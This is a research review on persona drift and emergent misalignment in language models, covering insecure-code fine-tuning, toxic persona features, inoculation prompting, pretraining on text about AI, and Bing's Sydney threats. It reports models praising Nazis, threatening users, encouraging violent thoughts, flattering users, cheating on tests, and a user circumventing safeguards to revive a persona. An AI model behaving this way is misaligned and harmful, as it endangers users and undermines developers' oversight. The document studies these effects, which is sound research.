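In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (June 2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with no human taking part. When a model debated a copy of itself, it tended to end up in a style particular to that model, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku, for example, increasingly commented on the conversation itself, while other models became flattering or combative.

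When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 24 percent closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way toward its partners' usual endpoints, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds. The other speaker's text can strongly influence a model, as Li and colleagues had found, but some models are much less affected than others.

These end states differ between models, and they aren't the opposite of the Assistant, contrary to what the claim that waluigis are attractors would predict. The most dramatic known case comes from an Anthropic report that Ko and Geiping describe. In more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the discussion moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with hardly any words. This behavior was far from the Assistant's character, and nobody had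 asked for it, but it did no harm and so was not an accident.

### How often drift leads to harm

No study has measured how often a model in ordinary conversation slides away from the Assistant and does harm as a result. The closest large-scale figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for replies that could distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming that a government agency was stalking the user. They found severe cases in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, or about 1 in 2,100, there were signs that the user's beliefs had become distorted, and the researchers consider this an underestimate. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severe cases would mean about 76,000 of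 them daily.

The pattern resembles the one that Lu and colleagues found. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the harms that Sharma and colleagues tracked, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Most types of reality distortion also grew worse as the conversation continued. But the study didn't measure which character the model was playing. The most common problem was eager agreement with what the user already believed, which an Assistant too anxious to please can show without becoming a different character. Only some of these cases can have involved persona drift, so 0.076 percent is a rough upper limit on how often drift accompanied severe reality distortion in that product that week. The figure doesn't cover threats or insults.

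The closest real-world parallel to Sydney is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

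The researchers selected these people because they had come to harm, so the percentages don't measure how common such behavior is. Long conversations may have brought out the new character, or the character may have kept people talking, since messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship tended to come before long stretches of further conversation. Some users also wanted that character. One participant asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one new conversation after another.

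## How training data changes the character a model plays

Training alters a model's parameters, so it can change the character the model plays in every conversation, while a saved description can bring a character back for only one conversation at a time. Since 2025, researchers have deliberately changed models' characters through training, and some of their models have expressed a wish to harm people after being trained only on flawed computer code.

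### What a reply implies about its author

The persona selection model predicts results of this kind because it treats each training example, with prompt $x$ and reply $y$, as evidence about the Assistant's character. Training should therefore also change the model's behavior on subjects the example doesn't mention, and the change need not be for the worse. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

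Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Suppose the reply contains a security flaw, and its author must be either a helper or a saboteur. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{saboteur} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{helper} \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(\text{saboteur})}{P(\text{helper})} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{saboteur})}{P(y \mid x, \text{helper})}.$$

Suppose a saboteur puts a flaw in half of its ordinary coding replies, and a helper does so by accident in one out of 20. Each flawed reply multiplies the odds of a saboteur by ten, so three turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into even odds. But if the user asked for flawed code, a helper would supply it about as readily as a saboteur. The two probabilities are then nearly equal, so the same reply gives almost no evidence about which character wrote it.

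### Insecure code, with and without a request

Betley and colleagues came close to testing this directly in their insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, the original case of emergent misalignment. Each of the 6,000 training exchanges paired an ordinary request for Python code with a reply containing insecure code. After this training, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts when asked unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

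*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly malicious. The second is more informative because only the user's messages differed from the original experiment.

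The effect was far from total. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted 20 percent rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterward because they showed interesting behavior. On the 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6 percent. An ideal reasoner using the invented numbers above would be certain the character was a saboteur long before the 6,000th example. Either training updates a model much less efficiently than Bayes' rule would, or most of the weight goes to another character, such as one who is careless or malicious only when writing code.

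There is good evidence that a model can play a character only in certain contexts, such as coding. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the classroom control with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they put the questions inside a note about preparing class materials, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned. (For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3 percent.) They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The question wasn't about recipes, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish, but this showed only in conversations about the sea.

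### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

If training strengthens a character the model had already learned, the network should contain some trace of that character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text.

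The team trained copies of GPT-4o on bad data and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model by adding each feature's direction to the network's activity. Ten features affected misalignment especially strongly. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the copies trained on bad data. The rise in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the others.

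Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm and satire, so a model that recommends robbing a bank may be playing a sarcastic columnist as much as a criminal. Copies trained on cartoonishly wrong advice gave more absurd answers than copies trained on subtle errors, as one would expect if different sorts of people give the two kinds of advice.

Wang and colleagues got the same broad effect by training on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, while good advice on those subjects did no harm. They also got it with reinforcement learning, by training the reasoning model o3-mini against a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains much less information than a written example, and no one showed the model how a malicious character talks, so it probably had such a character available already. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model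 sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or DAN, the jailbreak character.

They also ran a test that bears on the Waluigi conjecture. If training in good behavior made the opposite character easier to reach, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests should have been harder to corrupt. It was about as easy to corrupt as the version that had, and in the reinforcement learning experiments, the versions without safety training became more misaligned than those with it. Schreiber and Goldstein did find that models that initially behaved better deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60, but they caution that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

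The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Training on 120 examples of secure code brought misaligned answers down to 0.1 percent, and the same amount of good health advice brought them down to 0.5 percent. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. GPT-4o then passed the standard tests, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string.

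### Persona vectors and where the features come from

Persona vectors are a simpler way to measure the same kind of change. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) needed only a description of a trait, such as "evil", to produce them. Lambert explains that each vector, like the Assistant Axis, is a difference between two averages, but it compares replies with and without the trait. Researchers can add or subtract the vector to strengthen or weaken the trait, or measure how far a model moves along it during training.

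Marks and colleagues rely most on the finding that training data, system prompts and examples in the context all move a model along the same vectors. This finding suggests that training a model on bad replies has something in common with telling it to be bad. It is weaker evidence that the vectors represent whole characters, since a model could have separate directions for insults and lying without any character that unites them. Chen and colleagues did find that the "evil" vector breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

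Two later studies looked for the origin of these structures. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent by steering with individual features. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for the text most closely associated with the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is about the most direct link between such features and pretraining that anyone has reported.

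Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave the model the same reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful, so any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. The differences from four unrelated subjects, including coding, overlapped heavily. Blocking this shared part of the activity throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size had no effect.

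Blocking the shared part also kept the model from learning the bad behavior it was training on, so it may have prevented broad misalignment by preventing most of the learning. Nadaf also started from a model that had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that the structure dates from pretraining. The contrast that made Betley and colleagues' experiment so persuasive disappeared in this model. After training on unrequested insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent when the user had asked for the code.

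### Inoculation prompting

Two teams independently turned the classroom control into a training method. The developer takes data containing a bad behavior, adds an instruction to produce that behavior, trains on the result, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for bullying.

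Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training*, added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example of insecure code. GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code, but its broad misalignment nearly disappeared. A prompt that described the subtle errors in the code also worked. A placebo prompt with nearly the same wording but no mention of the errors did not work, so the effect depended on the prompt's meaning.

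The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, tested the method on four problems in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time* (2025). In one, they trained a small base model on programs that cheat by producing the right output only for the one test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for cheating, the model cheated less afterward and solved more problems correctly. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse. The method could also be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

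The persona account explains these results well, but Tan and colleagues explain them without personas. When a model already gives a reply high probability, training on that reply changes the parameters less. For a single prediction, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. If an instruction raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, $1 - p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Training then has little effect on the model's general behavior.

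This explanation covers cases that seem to have little to do with character. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often in capitals. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating, and an instruction describing that pattern kept the model from relying on it. Inoculation prompting is therefore weaker evidence for personas than it first appears. But the two explanations can work together, since the model's picture of the Assistant as competent and honest could be what makes unrequested insecure code surprising.

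An inoculated model can also still show the bad behavior under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated GPT-4.1 became misaligned when its system prompt described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model did not. In another test, they used data that makes a model take on the persona of Hitler when a question asks for a distinctive answer format, and inoculated with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Questions in that format then rarely brought out the persona without a further prompt, but it came back when the system prompt contained an instruction never to adopt any unexpected characters. Nardo had argued that a rule against a behavior can suggest that behavior. This apparently happened here, perhaps just because the rule shared so many words with the training instruction.

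### Models that barely change

Emergent misalignment doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. They counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code, since any fine-tuning can degrade behavior a little. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, counted as misaligned both times. Three others did once.

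Where the effect appeared, it could be extreme. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code, completed a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. The secure-code copy wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

The misalignment also tended to appear after the model had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment through step 8 of 40, by which point it had learned 93 percent of the coding task. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is an avoidable result of too much training.

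Size can't be the only factor, because Wang and colleagues cite work in which much smaller models, with 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time after training on bad advice. Insecure code seems to be an unusually weak cause of misalignment. The results also vary considerably among small models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models, and in one of them harmful training raised the misalignment rate only from 13.5 to 13.7 percent. All eight became less coherent, so some apparently evil answers may come from a damaged model rather than a new character.

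### Explanations without personas

The most developed rival explanation is that bad behavior spreads from the training data to similar prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and used the network's activity before the harmful training to measure how close each prompt was to the harmful data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more evil answers after the training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. That figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. Even so, this method can predict which prompts will draw more evil answers before the harmful training starts, and the persona account has usually not offered such predictions.

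Li, Dai and colleagues give three further reasons for concluding that harmful training doesn't switch a model to an evil persona. Rewriting the same bad content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by about half, although the implied author was presumably no kinder. The internal direction associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. In the model OLMo-3.1, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had nothing in common. Finally, when the researchers told a model to be evil, its answers showed no relation to distance.

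This is strong evidence against a complete switch but weaker evidence against the persona account in general, which allows a character's weight to depend on the context. If harmful training ties a bad character to certain kinds of conversation, as it did with the fish recipes, that character should appear more often in similar conversations, so distance would predict misalignment on either account. Distance also doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice leads to praise for dictators or plans to rob banks rather than other kinds of error. The directions are harder to reconcile with one shared bad character, and they conflict with Nadaf's finding that coding shares its persona structure with other subjects. The two studies used different models and measurements, so both could be right.

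The accounts differ mainly on whether the bad answers come from one consistent character, and there is some evidence against the persona account. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models fill in questionnaires while playing assigned roles. After harmful training, they gave more extreme ratings, and their answers to the same question in the same role varied more between attempts. Inside Qwen3-235B, the differences between roles had also collapsed into fewer dimensions. On this view, harmful training damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. The paper describes this damage as only one aspect of emergent misalignment, and it could occur alongside a shift toward toxic characters.

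Alternatively, harmful training could merely wear away earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has this idea in its subtitle, and Schreiber and Goldstein consider their results consistent with it. But the versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without safety training had less to wear away, and they became at least as misaligned. Erosion alone also doesn't explain well why adding the toxic persona feature produced malice in a model whose safety training was intact.

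### Pretraining text about AI

All of these experiments changed a finished or nearly finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. This filtering affected about 9 percent of the documents. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

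Each test question described such a choice and offered two options. For instance, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers or to the AI's own values. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions, but not like those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
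|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a far larger effect than removing bad ones. This effect also carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered, while the smaller effect of the bad examples did not. The tests were simple, though, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition.

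Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in post-training. Marks and colleagues summarize the study as showing that text about malign AI leads to a more malign assistant. That is true of some versions of the experiment in which the bad examples came only near the end of pretraining, but not of this one.

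Pretraining on good examples also didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment later, so a developer can evidently still make a model's character worse through training, even if it started out better.

### Sydney in later models

Gwern warned that coverage of Sydney would end up in the training data of later models, and it soon did. In August 2024, the Twitter user xlr8harder showed Llama 3.1 405B Base writing as Sydney, including a rant about Kevin Roose. Roose later wrote an article about trying to make peace with language models.

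Sydney was at most a mixture of traits from many speakers for Bing's original model, but for models trained after February 2023 it is a well-known character with a name, a history and published dialogue. An outburst in Sydney's style from a newer model would therefore more clearly meet the condition that the character was available from pretraining.

But a base model can imitate almost anyone it has read about, so Llama's performance shows only that it could play Sydney, not that it would do so unprompted. Tice and colleagues' results are mixed on whether the coverage makes finished assistants more hostile. Removing text about AI made their base model behave better, which supports Gwern's concern. But adding stories about bad AI throughout pretraining left the post-trained model slightly better behaved. No one seems to have tested the effect of removing only the coverage of Sydney.

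### What each experiment changed

The 2016 tests depend on whether harm would remain if the objective, the checking or the learning were different. These experiments can help determine that, but only for the factors they varied.

| Experiment | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure or insecure code | Starting model, training formula, requests | Assistant's replies |
| Insecure code, requested or not | Starting model, training formula, assistant's replies | User's messages |
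| Inoculation prompting | Starting model, training formula, assistant's replies | One instruction in the prompt |
| Reinforcement learning on advice | Starting model, questions | What the grader rewarded |
| Early stopping | Starting model, training formula, data | Number of training steps |
| Steering with a persona feature | Parameters, questions | Network's activity while writing |
| Pretraining text about AI | Model design, training formula, post-training | Text about AI |

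Only the reinforcement learning experiments changed the training objective. In the other training experiments, changing the data or the length of training was enough to change how the model behaved. The early-stopping experiment is especially relevant to faulty learning because more training made the large models worse even though the objective and the data stayed the same. None of the experiments varied how often a person checked the model's answers during training, so they don't directly test whether closer supervision would have prevented the harm.

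## Is it a wrong objective, or one too costly to check?

Under the 2016 test, an objective is wrong if it does harm even when a system learns it perfectly from infinite data. Text prediction can easily seem to be a wrong objective, because a better predictor will continue an ugly conversation more faithfully.

### The perfect predictor

The case that Sydney came from a wrong objective runs as follows:

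1. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next.
2. In the text people write, quarrels usually go on for a while, and a character who has made one threat often makes another.
3. A model that had learned perfectly from infinite text would therefore continue a quarrelsome transcript with more quarreling.
4. If the transcript is a real chat, this harms a user who didn't ask for it.
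5. The harm survives perfect learning and infinite data, so the objective was wrong.

The third step has a close precedent in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. The researchers told Codex to write correct code but showed it existing code with subtle bugs, such as counting one step too far. It then wrote more bugs than it did after good code. They thought unfamiliar input was unlikely to be a large factor, because the GitHub code Codex was trained on is full of such bugs. Codex could do better, but it continued bad code with bad code, which the researchers called misalignment.

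Later models do the same. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), GPT-3.5 completed ordinary code correctly 45 percent of the time. In bug-prone code, it was correct 23 percent of the time and wrote buggy code 33 percent of the time.

However, real models are not perfect predictors, and some of their bad output has other causes. The models in *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) generated buggy code much more often than the fixed versions, even though their training data contained fewer bugs than fixes. A perfect predictor should have favored the more common version. By one measure, the models did assign higher probabilities to the fixed code, so part of the problem may lie in how software picks words from those probabilities.

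The second step also applies to the threat to von Hagen, which Bing made in its first reply, before any quarrel, because the argument doesn't require one. A perfect predictor that samples its text produces each continuation as often as it really occurs. If one in a hundred documents that open with a hacker greeting the machine he hacked go on to a threat from the machine, the predictor will threaten one in a hundred users who open that way.

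### Two objectives, two verdicts

An obvious objection is that the test should use the post-training objective, since Microsoft did not release a bare text predictor. If a reward model scored every reply as a careful contractor would, and Bing's model had learned to get the highest possible score in every possible conversation, it would never have threatened anyone. The objective would then pass the test, because perfect learning would remove the harm, and the fault would lie in the learning. Much the same holds if Gwern was right that the model had learned mainly from sample dialogues, as long as an infinite supply of them would include quarrels that the assistant handles well.

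So the same test gives opposite results for the same chatbot, depending on which training objective it is applied to. Amodei and colleagues assume a single formal objective and give no rule for a system trained on two in turn. Their loose definition of an accident favors the post-training objective, because it starts from a designer with a task in mind, and only post-training is meant to produce an assistant. But Marks and colleagues hold that the finished chatbot still predicts what a character would write. If they are right, pretraining still explains why a hostile context can make a chatbot abandon its role.

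The objection also overstates what perfect post-training would do. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out the exact optimum of the usual RLHF objective, which adds up reward and subtracts a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

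where $r(x)$ is the reward for text $x$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each text keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A hostile reply with a low reward becomes rarer, but its probability never reaches zero.

How rare hostile replies become depends on the starting model and on the difference in reward between hostile and polite replies. In an invented example, the starting model is hostile 1 percent of the time in a calm chat and 50 percent of the time during a quarrel.

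| Reward gap | Hostile replies in a calm chat | Hostile replies in a quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 50% |
| 2 times $\beta$ | 0.14% | 12% |
| 5 times $\beta$ | 0.007% | 0.7% |

These results assume perfect learning, so the hostile replies come from the objective itself. With a strong penalty, they occur in about one of every eight turns of a quarrel. So even the post-training objective can meet the first test, though for a much rarer harm.

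Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly measured what people want. In practice, training without the penalty makes models repetitive and less fluent. A developer could instead give zero probability to any text that breaks a rule and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Korbak and colleagues use the example of cursing, which is easy to detect, but enforcing a rule against threats requires something that can recognize every threat.

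The formula describes an ideal more than a typical training run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. InstructGPT's $\gamma$ term also kept the pretraining objective in use during RLHF.

The formula is still useful because it combines the starting model and the reward into one target. Korbak and colleagues use it to separate two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target and failing to get close to the right one. These correspond roughly to the first and third causes of accidents in the 2016 taxonomy. For Sydney, the dispute is then about how often it made threats compared with how often the target would produce them. Threats up to the target's rate are the fault of the objective, and any beyond it are the fault of the learning.

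Nobody outside the two companies knows either number. The contrast with ChatGPT suggests that the standard objective makes such outbursts very rare when a developer trains on it thoroughly, so most of what Bing did was probably a failure of learning. But the two models differ, and the comparison assumes that Microsoft had a similar objective.

### Too many faults under one root

Another weakness of the perfect-predictor argument is that it can be used to blame the pretraining objective for almost any failure. Ouyang and colleagues blamed that objective for made-up facts, biased or toxic text, and ignored instructions. Each criticism is fair, since the internet contains plenty of all three and a perfect predictor would reproduce them. But if invented citations, racist jokes and Sydney all belong under the first root for the same reason, we learn little about Sydney by putting it there.

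A defender could reply that a category can include many faults without being wrong. This one also excludes plain incompetence, because the argument applies only to faults that are common in human text. Few writers would make Claude Haiku 4.5's mistake about 3 + 5, for example, and a better predictor would probably have avoided it.

I think attributing so many faults to one cause is still a serious problem, because we look for causes to learn what to fix. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model further without changing the pretraining objective, and this affected the faults very differently. In tasks where the answer should come only from the given text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41 percent to 21 percent. Toxic outputs fell by about 25 percent when the prompt asked for respect, and bias did not improve significantly. We couldn't have predicted from the faults' shared cause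 in pretraining which ones further training would reduce.

It is also unclear whether the choice of text is part of the objective. When Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text but kept the same training formula, their base model made far fewer bad choices. This could count as changing the objective, since "infinite data" has to mean infinite data of some kind, and they changed the kind. It could also count as improving the data, which falls under faulty learning in the 2016 scheme.

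### An objective that leaves character out

A milder version of the charge is that the objective contained too little about character. Amodei and colleagues argue, using side effects such as the broken vase, that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. The designer should have asked for the task to be done within common-sense constraints. Perhaps chatbot developers similarly asked for helpful answers but forgot to specify what character should give them.

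The best-known argument of this kind is in *the void*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025). When developers first had language models write as a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text contained no examples of one. The model had to predict a character it had almost no information about. According to the summary of the essay in *Jan's Shortform*, the system prompt and training in being helpful, honest and harmless constrained this character only lightly. More of its traits appeared later, as text about chatbots entered the training data of newer ones.

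A commenter on *the void* compared this to writing dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. The writer has notes on the climate of the xyzzy's planet and the things it commonly says. The notes don't cover its favorite video games or how it responds to teasing, so the writer makes something up and builds on it. Microsoft's leaked instructions likewise didn't specify how a positive, engaging character should respond when a user tells it that it has the year wrong.

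Other commenters disputed how much the gap matters after post-training. One imagined a model with only a good and a bad persona, and argued that more text about misaligned AI might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, while post-training shifts it far more. The reply was that many different characters behave equally well during training, and the pretraining text affects which of them the model ends up with.

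Bayes' rule supports the reply. If two characters would both write a training example, it isn't evidence for one over the other, and a million more like it wouldn't be either. Post-training can therefore overwhelm pretraining only with examples that one character would be more likely to write than the other. Another commenter reasonably doubted that real training is Bayesian enough for this argument to apply. But the results from Tice and colleagues point the same way, since the benefit of the stories about well-behaved AI persisted after post-training.

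A later post by the same writer, nostalgebraist's *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, is harder to reconcile with the essay. It reports that assistants' characters seem to be getting less coherent even as the models become more capable. If text about chatbots were steadily filling the gap, we would expect newer assistants to have more definite characters. However, these are one person's impressions, and the newer models also had different post-training.

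### How far the vase comparison holds

Optimization favors breaking the vase because that saves the robot a little time and the objective has no penalty for the damage. Sydney's threats can't be explained this way, because they didn't help Bing answer questions. When the objective doesn't determine a chatbot's character, the character depends on what the pretraining text makes likely.

This changes the remedy. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because the environment is already fairly good by human standards. They therefore suggest penalizing change relative to what would happen if the robot did nothing or followed a policy known to be safe. The $\beta$ penalty in RLHF has much the same form, but its baseline is the starting model, which isn't a safe baseline for a chatbot because it can already write as vindictive characters. Penalizing change protects those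 characters along with everything else in the model.

The comparison also exaggerates how much the objective left out. The robot's reward doesn't include the vase, but a threat lowers a chatbot's reward because almost any contractor would rank it below a polite answer. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, contractors even recorded whether each reply was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Bing's training may have lacked examples of the situations in which the model would make threats. If so, the objective penalized threats but was seldom applied to them during training, which makes this a problem of checking or of data.

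### Why it is not reward hacking

In the 2016 taxonomy, the other way an objective can be wrong is reward hacking, where bad behavior scores well. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing fewer messes can score well by disabling its vision. Sydney's insults would not have scored well under any reward based on what users or contractors liked.

Flattery is a better candidate, since people often rate it highly. But commenters on *the void* disagreed about its origin. One blamed reinforcement learning, and another answered that studies had mostly found flattery in models before reinforcement learning, with little or no increase afterward. A third pointed to an extremely flattering model released by OpenAI, which more or less attributed the flattery to reinforcement learning.

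Bing's declaration of love to Roose could be a harder case. If the personality shaping that Parakhin described had rewarded the model for keeping people in conversation, declaring love to them might have scored very well. But there is no evidence that the shaping worked this way.

### How much conversation raters see

The second cause applies when the designer can recognize good behavior but can't practically check for it often. In a long chat, for example, a rater has to read 39 earlier replies to rate the fortieth. Raters might therefore see few long conversations, and the model would have to generalize from shorter ones.

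Published training data partly supports this. InstructGPT learned from single replies, mostly to requests for a piece of writing or an answer. *Llama 2* (2023), on Meta's chat models, describes over a million comparisons between answers, and Meta deliberately added more multi-turn conversations as the work went on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives lengths for Llama 3's data. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares two open post-training datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk.

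| Data | How much of it is conversation |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT prompts for comparisons | 8.4% are chat |
| Llama 3 comparisons | 3.8 turns per dialogue on average |
| Tulu | 4.5% of examples go beyond one question and answer |
| SmolTalk | 70% have several turns, nearly all with six messages or fewer |

Multi-turn data is therefore common in some recipes and rare in others, but conversations of 15 questions, the length at which Microsoft said the trouble occurred, are scarce in all the data whose lengths are known. The two open datasets contain example dialogues, not ratings, so they are better evidence of what models train on than of how much raters have time to read. No comparable figures exist for Bing.

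The way companies collect ratings also leaves a gap. Lambert explains that raters normally judge only the last reply in a conversation. When they do judge every reply, the conversation usually continues from the answer they chose. If one of two answers is an insult, the rater picks the other, and the insult drops out of the conversation. Raters therefore seldom see what the model does after it has insulted someone, which is the dangerous case if one insult makes the next much more likely, as in the earlier invented example.

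Lambert also says that a rater who writes the prompts may favor replies that flatter the rater. It could be better to have someone else judge the replies, but this is impractical because the conversation has to continue in real time.

### Whether cost explains Sydney

The length of conversations can't explain the earliest outbursts, such as the threat to von Hagen and the distress over lost memories. A contractor could have judged either reply in under a minute. The hard part was thinking of the situation beforehand, such as a web search that turns up the user's own tweets about the chatbot's secret rules. Amodei and colleagues describe the second root as "bad extrapolations from limited samples", and the samples here were surely limited, but that was because nobody had imagined the case. A cheaper way of rating replies would not have added it to the samples.

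The second test is also too easy to pass if taken literally. If a person had judged every possible reply during training, almost any fault that people can recognize would have gone away. The second root would then cover nearly every accident, as the first did with the perfect predictor. Assigning an accident to the second root requires some evidence that the fault remained because checking was too costly.

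The evidence suggests that cost didn't stop Microsoft from checking Bing's behavior, since it could afford to test hostile exchanges in bulk with the simulator that Sarah Bird described. If the report of OpenAI's warnings is right, Microsoft skipped checks that it could have paid for. The 2016 scheme doesn't distinguish between a company that skips checks because it is in a hurry and one that has run out of ways to check.

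One experiment suggests how much ratings of whole conversations would add. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) trained models for teaching dialogues, some with feedback on single turns and some with feedback on whole conversations, and used another language model to judge the results. The three whole-conversation methods beat the best single-turn method in 60 to 65 percent of comparisons, while that single-turn method beat supervised fine-tuning in 84 percent. Single-turn feedback therefore brought most of the benefit in these lessons, but the lessons were polite and don't test how a model behaves in a quarrel.

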